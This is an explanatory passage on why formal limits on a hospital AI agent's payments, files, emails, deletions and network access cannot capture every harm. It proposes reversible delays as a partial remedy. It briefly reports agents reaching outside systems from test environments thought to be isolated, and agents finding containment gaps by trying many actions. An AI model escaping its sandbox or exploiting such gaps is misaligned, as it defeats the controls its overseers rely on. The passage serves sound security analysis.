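| Payments | No more than £500 a day | Whether the hospital needed what the agent bought |
| Files | The agent reads only one folder | Whether someone has put patients' records in it |
| Email | Only to addresses on a list, and at most 20 a day | Whether a message misleads the person who reads it |
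| Deletion | Only after a person approves | Whether that person understood what they were approving |
| Network | Connections to two named servers only | What those servers do with the agent's requests |

The agent may satisfy every limit in the table and still tell the wrong patient that an operation is cancelled. The harm depends on who reads the message and what they do next. A stricter rule might prohibit information in patients' records from influencing any email. Engineers can state that rule precisely too, but it would prevent the agent from sending appointment reminders. Someone has to decide which information may leave the hospital and for what purpose.

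*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security. In its list of the most important priorities, permission rules for AI agents came third and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of its authors work for companies that could benefit from these recommendations, and they disclose this.

Limits on an agent also depend on assumptions about other software. If one of the two permitted servers forwards any request it receives, the agent can reach far more than two servers. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had wrongly thought were isolated. An agent may try thousands of actions to complete a task, so it can find a gap that people would rarely find in ordinary use. A long record without leaks is therefore weak evidence that an environment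 will contain a more capable agent.

Engineers can often make an action easier to reverse even when they cannot predict its consequences. The hospital's software could hold each email for ten minutes and keep deleted files for 30 days. Engineers can specify both delays exactly and prove that the software enforces them. The delays help only if someone notices the mistake in time. Once a patient has acted on a message, the hospital may not be able to undo the harm.
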